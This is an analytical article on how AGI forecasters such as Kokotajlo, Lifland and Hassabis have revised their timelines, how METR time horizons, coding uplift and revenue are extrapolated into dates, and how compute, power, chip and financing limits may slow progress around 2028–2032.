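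*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish article published by Sözcü in October 2026, reports that Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so his AGI median would have to be earlier, but this forecast is hard to place in the series because the article doesn't date the interview. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the whole team changed its forecasts again.

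By April 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had returned to almost exactly where it was in 2021. His expected wait had shrunk from about eight years to about three only because five years had passed. Over the same period, Lifland's median moved about 26 years earlier. Their forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021, 11 in January 2024, when they began drafting *AI 2027*, and 3 when they published it. Most of the gap closed before they started working together on the scenario, almost entirely because Lifland's forecast moved towards Kokotajlo's.

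### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives his AGI forecasts as a range of years from the day he speaks. Converting each range into calendar dates makes his forecasts easier to compare.

| When he said it | What he said | What it means in calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years" away | Unclear |
| Autumn 2024 | As little as ten years away | About 2034 or later |
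| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | 2029 to 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's 2023 remark comes from Bove's *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (2023), and his December 2025 range from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. NDTV reports the years he named in May 2026. His April and June forecasts come from a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The latest range comes from a *Wall Street Journal* magazine profile, reprinted in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about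 to change radically*.

The "two to three years" he forecast in October 2026 is his shortest wait yet, and press reports presented it as his most urgent forecast, but those dates all fall within the range he gave in January 2025. In the 21 months between the two forecasts, he moved several years later and then came back. His October forecast is a little over a year earlier than his June 2026 one, comparing the midpoints of the two ranges.

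Some of this change may be in Hassabis's wording rather than his beliefs. He attaches no probabilities to his ranges, so "five to ten years" and "2029 or 2030" could both describe a broad range of dates in which he thinks those around 2030 are most likely. His definition of AGI has remained demanding. In the Mint text, he requires a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that his test is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make the discoveries Einstein made in 1905.

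Hassabis gives little explanation for the change. Where the profile gives his new range, he says only that he is "updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide links his growing confidence to the progress of AI agents, which in May he called a practice run for AGI. 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, his drug-design company, but quotes nothing from him that connects it to the date. Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so listeners can't tell how much of that language reflects his forecast.

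### Amodei, Altman and Legg

Amodei said in January 2025 that he was more confident than ever that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away, which means 2027 or the start of 2028. FutureSearch reports that his forecast moved to a later date during 2025 but gives no reason. In May 2026 NDTV reported that he expected AI to be better than people at almost everything not much after 2027. The quotation is undated and closely matches what he told an interviewer in January 2025, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in May 2026.

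The same article includes an even older forecast. NDTV's summary says that Elon Musk expects AGI "possibly within the next two years", but this is based on a statement he made in April 2024, so the two years had already passed.

Sam Altman of OpenAI hasn't given a series of dates for AGI. In November 2024 he said that progress continued, and in January 2025, after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, he wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That statement was about method and gave no date. In February 2026, at a summit in India, he said that superintelligence could be two years away. NDTV treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. If Altman meant something beyond AGI, he was implying that AGI could come before 2028.

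Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed since 2011. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. His distribution had a long right tail, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which puts the median at about 2027. He made the forecast conditional on nothing "crazy" happening, such as a nuclear war. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%.

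Legg's forecast is unusual because it predates the deep learning boom, so it can't have been a response to ChatGPT or METR's charts. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that it goes back to reading Ray Kurzweil, who argued around the turn of the century that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. However, typical human ability is an undemanding definition of "human-level", and a forecaster who keeps the same date but settles on a lower bar has in effect made the forecast a little later.

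### People who moved later or stayed late

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Two months later he tried the newest coding agents and was astonished. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes him as saying that the programming profession was being "dramatically refactored". He was talking about his own field, and Twyman reports no new date for AGI. The remark is compatible with his earlier forecast, although people often cite it as evidence that he changed his mind.

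According to Twyman, Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast concluded early in 2026 that AI progress was in a slump, then changed his mind within a couple of months based on programmers' reactions to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's revenue, and METR's time horizons. Wiblin sounds more cautious in his own review of the year's evidence, which he finds less decisive than it first appears. He notes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. The experiments he looks at include a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

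Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, gives a similar reason why forecasts generally moved later during 2025. According to Antena 3, he said many people pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He also thinks they had begun to notice how much inertia there is in the real world. The inertia argument is about AI's effects on society, though, and most of the milestones these forecasters use don't depend on those effects.

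Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has consistently expected AGI to arrive late. When Kokotajlo said "around 2030" in November 2025, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, welcomed him as a fellow doubter that AGI would come this decade. That was reasonable, given Kokotajlo's median of 2030. But Marcus also said that AGI was definitely not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's median of 2030, with "lots of uncertainty", leaves a substantial chance of AGI before then.

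### The reasons they give

| Kind of reason | Revisions for which forecasters gave it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured results and trends | Lifland in July 2022, December 2024 and July 2025; Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026; Wiblin in 2026 | Earlier, except in July 2025 |
| The forecaster's own model | Lifland in December 2024 and in April, July and November 2025 | Both |
| Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo in November 2025; Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026 | Both |
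| Experience of new models and agents | Kokotajlo in April 2026; Hassabis and Wiblin in 2026; Karpathy in December 2025, without a new date | Earlier |
| Revenue | Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026; Wiblin in 2026 | Earlier |
| Claims by company insiders | Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026 | Earlier |
| Other forecasters' views | Lifland in January and mid-2024; Kokotajlo in February and August 2025 | Both |
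| None on record | Kokotajlo in 2020 and December 2022; Amodei and Hassabis in 2025 | Both |

In these histories, forecasters most often cite measured results and trends as reasons for changing their dates. They cite revenue and claims by AI company insiders only in 2026, and only in support of earlier dates. Revenue may not have come up before then because there was little of it.

The reasons forecasters gave in 2026 also overlap. When Anthropic releases a better coding model, METR measures a longer time horizon, programmers are impressed, and Anthropic sells more subscriptions. A forecaster who cites all three is citing effects of the same release, and should change their date less than if the three were independent evidence.

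Other forecasters' views can make a forecaster's date later as well as earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to programmers was growing. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the boost doubled about every three and a half months. Lifland and colleagues explain that he used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

The largest revisions are the least well explained. Lifland's median moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and he says he has forgotten his reasons for the two revisions that account for 15 of those years. Kokotajlo's moved earlier by 40 years between 2018 and November 2020. Half of that change is inferred from a single percentage, and the other half coincided with a change in the milestone he was forecasting. The carefully explained revisions are mostly recent and amount to a year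 or two each.

Revisions of that size may be close to the smallest a forecaster can report reliably. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster said their own dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking their numbers and thinking harder, they found they were close to Lifland on both coding automation and AGI, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

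## How do forecasters turn measured trends into a date?

One common way to date a milestone is to extrapolate. The forecaster picks something that has grown steadily as AI has improved and works out when it will reach a level that seems high enough for the milestone. There are five steps:

1. Choose a measure of progress.
2. Estimate its present value and its doubling time.
3. Choose the value that counts as reaching the milestone.
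4. Extrapolate from the present value to the milestone value.
5. Adjust the date for anything the calculation leaves out.

If the measure grows exponentially, the extrapolation is a single line:

time to milestone = doubling time × log2(milestone value ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Eightfold growth takes three doublings, or 15 months at five months per doubling. An error of a factor of two in the current value or the milestone value moves the date by only one doubling time, but the same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait. The milestone value is the hardest input to check because no AI has reached the milestone yet.

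The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations in unusual detail. Its computer model first estimates a date for the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which coding AIs could replace a leading company's programmers, and then estimates dates for later milestones. The project has used three measures to estimate when AC will arrive: METR's time horizons, coding uplift (how much faster AI makes a company's programmers) and AI company revenue.

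### Time horizons

METR hires people with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on tasks from those fields. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.

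METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula, which simplifies to this for a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

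*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

METR times people who know nothing about the project beforehand, so a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a new hire or freelancer about 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the AI can do half a day's worth of an experienced employee's job, or that it can work alone for 12 hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, and estimated the coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at about two minutes.

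### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. There are only about 230 tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has little data on where it starts to fail, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

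This was already a problem for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR altered the model's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

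A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. Without the tasks whose contents are public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours. It counts only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics, so a company could train for them without meaning to. One reply was that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data also support exponential growth. That is fair, but it doesn't make any single measurement more precise.

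The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. One researcher's rough correction for this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the researcher couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

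These errors change a forecast's date only slightly if the doubling time is right. Cutting today's horizon by 30% adds about half a doubling, or two months if horizons double every four months. The larger worry is that the errors are worst for the newest models. If METR has overestimated their horizons but not those of older models, its estimate of the doubling time is also too short.

### The April 2026 revision

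In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project attributes this largely to two changes. He shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, because METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend and the latest models had kept up with it. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months.

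The table below shows roughly what each of Kokotajlo's changes does by itself. It is an illustration, not the project's own calculation, and assumes an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, 2,000 working hours per year, and plain exponential growth.

| Doubling time | AC requires a 3-year horizon | AC requires a 1-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | May 2031 | August 2030 |
| 4 months | January 2030 | June 2029 |

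Together, the two changes bring AC forward by almost two years. The shorter doubling time alone brings it forward 16 months, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward nine. Kokotajlo based the first change on measurements and the second only on his impression of a model.

Choosing a doubling time also required some judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo knew that horizons had been doubling about every four months, but he expected growth to slow towards its long-run average. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) he suggested that companies had temporarily sped up growth by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, and that they couldn't keep expanding it at that rate once it used most of their training compute. Four months later the slowdown hadn't appeared, and he adopted the faster rate.

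Nobody has a good way to choose the required horizon. Kokotajlo asked in the same December post whether one month would be enough or whether AC would need 100 years. Those answers are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. Lifland's own estimate at the time was 125 years. Requiring a task longer than any human career is one way to allow for METR's tasks being tidier than real programming.

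### Growth that speeds up

Even after both changes, the table puts AC about a year later than Kokotajlo's actual median. This is mainly because the AI Futures Model, unlike the table, allows the doublings to get faster and includes AI speeding up AI research.

Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so starting from May 2026 the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. A one-year horizon would arrive after 25 months instead of 37, in June 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's April median, but only by coincidence, since the 10% is invented. (The real model ties the change to growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency, and not to the calendar.)

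The required horizon also matters much less if doublings speed up. Raising it from one year to 125 years delays AC by 28 months if the doubling time stays at four months, but by eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. AI Futures Project argues that the time horizon must then become infinite in a finite time, which cannot happen on an exponential trend.

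In the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader with a background in physics objected that an infinite horizon makes no sense for a finite machine. The reader estimated that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman with a finite horizon. Chess programs kept improving at a steady rate long after they overtook people, and nobody describes them as having an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which both people and AIs get further on a task the longer they spend on it. Today's AIs start ahead, but people gain more from each extra hour and eventually overtake them. Once AIs gain more per hour as well, people never catch up at any task length, which is what he means by an infinite horizon.

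Kokotajlo agreed that assuming plain exponential growth and a lower required horizon would also be reasonable, but the choice greatly affects the date. In December 2025 he reported that plain exponential growth, with his other assumptions unchanged, would delay AC by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, it would arrive in 2030. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), calculates that the parameter controlling how quickly doublings speed up could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's data can't yet show whether growth is plain exponential, because the difference would be clearest at long horizons, which METR can't measure reliably.

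### AI speeding up AI research

Coding agents help AI companies run more experiments, which lead to better models, which are in turn better coding agents. If this feedback is strong, progress speeds up even if doubling the time horizon never gets easier.

Two things weaken it. Software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and programmers who write experiments ten times faster still have to wait for the computers to run them.

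The model behind *AI 2027* wrongly and implicitly assumed that doubling research output would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the extra output lasted, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It also overstated how much AIs would help before they could code by themselves, partly because of a bug. With Lifland's median assumptions, the December 2025 model put the arrival of a superhuman coder (a slightly higher bar than AC) five years later than the old model had. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to weaker research feedback and another to including the compute needed for experiments. Improvements to the model changed the team's views more than new data about AI did.

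Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It tracks the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest and are always the bottleneck, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. METR reports a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and says he built the model in about 15 hours, so the exact year deserves little weight. But the result suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on assuming that time horizons become infinite.

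### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the project preferred coding uplift to time horizons. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one. That gives:

months to AC = doubling time × log2[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x now, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. The other rows use different inputs.

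| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The uplift required for AC is less of a problem here than the required time horizon was. Using the full model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months.

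Today's uplift is much harder to estimate. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as a rough lower bound, since a METR study had found 1.04x to 1.2x and METR believed those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is a poor guide to how much they get done. Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate, averaging 4x in an internal survey in April 2026, while Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between these figures, but no study has measured it.

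The doubling time rests on even less evidence, mainly two surveys of Anthropic staff. They reported an uplift of 1.25x in the first survey, which was about a model released in September 2025, and 4x in the second, seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months.

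AI Futures Project correctly points out that if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time doesn't change. But the two surveys weren't quite alike, since the 1.25x was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4x was a geometric mean. Two data points also aren't enough to establish whether growth is exponential.

A more basic objection, from a commenter on the August update, is that a speed-up of any size doesn't show that AI can work without people. By Kwa's formula, if AI instantly does 95% of the coding and people do the remaining 5%, programmers are 20 times faster. But if AI can't do that 5% at all, a company without programmers can't finish anything, and AC hasn't arrived. 20x is the right threshold only if AIs can by then do the last few tasks at least badly. The full model assumes something like this, because its authors think it unrealistic that AI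 would never be able to do some important coding tasks.

### Revenue

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. The forecasters expect this growth to slow soon and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year, or a doubling every 4.3 to 5.2 months. They then guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when AC arrives.

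That guess is hard to check. If revenue grew five to seven times a year, it would grow 17 to 31 times in the 21 months that the simple uplift formula gives. A forecaster who thinks AC requires about that much growth will get a similar date from both methods. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. AI Futures Project noted in a December 2025 post that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. A simpler version of the method in the same post started with $20 billion of revenue and assumed it would grow 4.1 times a year. On that assumption, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031.

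### Adjusting the answer

Each forecaster weights the three methods, with uplift getting the most weight, and the model combines their results. The forecasters then adjust the combined result by hand. Lifland and colleagues published these dates for AC in August 2026, assuming that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
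| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's estimate only one month earlier, because AI seemed to be progressing at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and made his forecast slightly more confident. His median is six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift formula because, in the full model, uplift grows faster as AC approaches.

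Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and the possibility that training data becomes scarce. He had reason to adjust the result, because when the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he chose 2030 instead, and he now thinks his own date was better. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

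The three forecasters all use the same model. Their 10% dates are only five months apart and their medians about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They mostly agree about how soon AC could plausibly arrive, and disagree about what happens if the trend does not continue.

To get from AC to TED-AI, the project's stand-in for AGI, the model estimates how quickly AIs would improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. There is less evidence for this part, and AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. In August 2026 the project added the time needed to retrain an AI after researchers find a better method, which made the modeled progress after AC somewhat slower. Halstead suspected there were other delays nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he made the step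 from AC to TED-AI last at least six months.

### How independent are the three methods?

Kokotajlo wrote in August that he was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and he took the agreement as some reason to be somewhat more confident. But the methods have a lot in common.

| What the methods share | How it affects them |
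|---|---|
| The rest of the model | Each method only sets how much effective compute AC requires. The same projections of computing power, staff and research feedback turn all three answers into dates. |
| One forecaster | Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, including what counts as reaching AC. |
| Anthropic | Its models helped set the recent horizon trend, its staff supplied the uplift surveys, and its sales informed the revenue estimate. |
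| Capability indexes | The revenue method uses ECI, and the project used Anthropic's version of the index to correct the doubling time for uplift. |

The shared projections are probably the most important of these. If projected computing power grows too quickly, all three dates will be too early but will still agree. Halstead noted that the team hadn't updated these projections since the previous December, and suspected they were now too low.

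The team also acknowledges that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures. Even without calculating anything, a forecaster who already expects AC around 2028 will find it natural to think that today's coding agents are most of the way to AC, and so will choose a lower required horizon, a lower required revenue and a higher present uplift.

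The agreement is some evidence for the date, because the underlying data come from sources as different as automatically scored tests, employees' opinions and customers' payments. If horizons had kept doubling while revenue stayed flat, no reasonable choice of inputs would have produced the same date. But the data are consistent with a wide range of dates. With Kokotajlo's April inputs and plain exponential growth, the time horizon method gives June 2029 in the illustration above, 13 months later than the simple uplift formula. The two agree only if horizons grow faster than exponentially or the required horizon is even lower. If he had used his own lower bound of 1.04x for present uplift, the uplift formula would have given spring 2030.

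## Why might AGI be likelier before about 2030 than just after?

Extrapolating AI progress to a date works only if the growth behind it continues. AI companies have sustained their progress by using several times more computing power each year, which has meant spending more money and hiring more researchers. At this rate they will run short of electricity, chips or money, perhaps between 2028 and 2032. If AGI depends on these inputs, its chance of arriving in any one year is highest while they are growing fastest and falls once their growth slows.

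### Benjamin Todd's version

In 2025 Benjamin Todd estimated that developers were using over four times as much computation to train their leading models each year. Better algorithms also made each calculation about three times as effective each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, someone would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by around 2028. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large, and GPT-2 could only just stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

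Todd thought such a model would cost around $10 billion to train, which the largest technology companies could afford. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and the generation after that trillions. He expected AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times more of them, but making fifty times more would be very hard. The supply of skilled people is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and steady progress needs more and more researchers because ideas get harder to find.

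He concluded that progress would probably slow between 2028 and 2032, unless AI was by then earning enough to pay for more growth or doing enough research to make up for the shortage of people. He put the odds of AI having transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly even, though he said his estimate could range from 30% to 80% depending on the day. His preferred milestone was AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research. He thought AI that could do almost all remote work might take longer, so his argument applies less directly to most definitions of AGI.

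### Where the limits come from

Todd drew on Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 analysis of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. The table shows how large a run each limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
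|---|---|
| Power, spread across US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays between calculations that must happen in sequence | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. A 2030 training run would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), and Epoch's best guess was that the best-supplied US company could secure about 8 GW. Another year of fourfold growth in training compute would need far more than 8 GW. But Epoch's main finding was that this growth could probably last until 2030. The analysis covered only what was technically feasible, not what companies would be willing to pay for.

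Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the computing power of the largest training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mainly because companies were more than doubling their spending on it each year. If that continued, the system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, a price Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable. Once spending leveled off, computing power would grow only as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028.

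### An early peak and a late median

Here is an invented forecast that follows this argument. The second column gives the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived by the start of that year.

| Year | Chance if AGI hasn't arrived yet | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
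| 2029 | 13% | 11.0% | 26.4% |
| 2030 | 10% | 7.4% | 33.8% |
| 2031 | 7% | 4.6% | 38.4% |
| 2032 | 5% | 3.1% | 41.5% |
| 2033–2037 | 3% a year | 8.3% | 49.7% |

For 2029, the third column is 11%, which is 13% of the 84.6% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. The most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2029, but the median is around the end of 2037.

The slowdown after 2029 does not make AGI likelier before 2030. If the yearly chance stayed at 13% from 2029 onwards, 2029 would still be the most likely year and the median would fall in 2032, so the limits make this forecaster's median more than five years later. To get a median of 2030, the forecaster would have to roughly double the chance in every year, which the limits don't justify.

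### The limits in 2026

Companies are spending far more on AI than analysts expected. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025, and forecasts $1.1 trillion for 2027, with almost no growth from then until 2030. That slowdown would be sharper and earlier than Todd's. But analysts raised their forecast for 2026 by half in six months, so their forecasts for 2030 are unreliable.

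Cash is a more serious constraint. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown about 23%. If those trends continue, spending will exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Four years later, spending would be more than three and a half times operating cash, and the companies would have to raise almost three-quarters of the money elsewhere. Some have already started. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity.

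Investors have so far been willing to finance new computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind new capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Most of the lenders wanted Broadcom or Google, which profit from the project, to promise to cover part of any losses. Those who lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, and would be repaid last, charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute in the near term. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to support more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so that plan could cost $1 trillion.

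Power has been less of an obstacle than the 2024 analysis suggested. The largest data centre Epoch AI lists has a power capacity of about 1.1 GW, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a single site would reach 6 GW in 2028.

The largest planned data centers seem to be growing a little more slowly than the trend. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch's list for that date, would have 3.7 million. But Hyperion seems to be ahead of schedule. Epoch's earlier article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had expected it in late 2029 or 2030, although the two dates may refer to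 different phases. The article argued that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

Chips may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. AI developers can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year. If all three companies tripled their spending each year, and chips kept delivering 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, the companies would need every AI chip in the world by about 2028. This rough calculation puts one limit at the start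 of Todd's window.

Memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is also scarce. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies sees tight supply and unprecedented pricing power for the three remaining global producers. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects memory and processor production, not US electricity, to be the bottleneck by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of his views. If he is right, the 2024 analysis put the limits in the wrong order but may still have been right about the date.

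### Toby Ord expects slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks progress will slow before companies run out of resources. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

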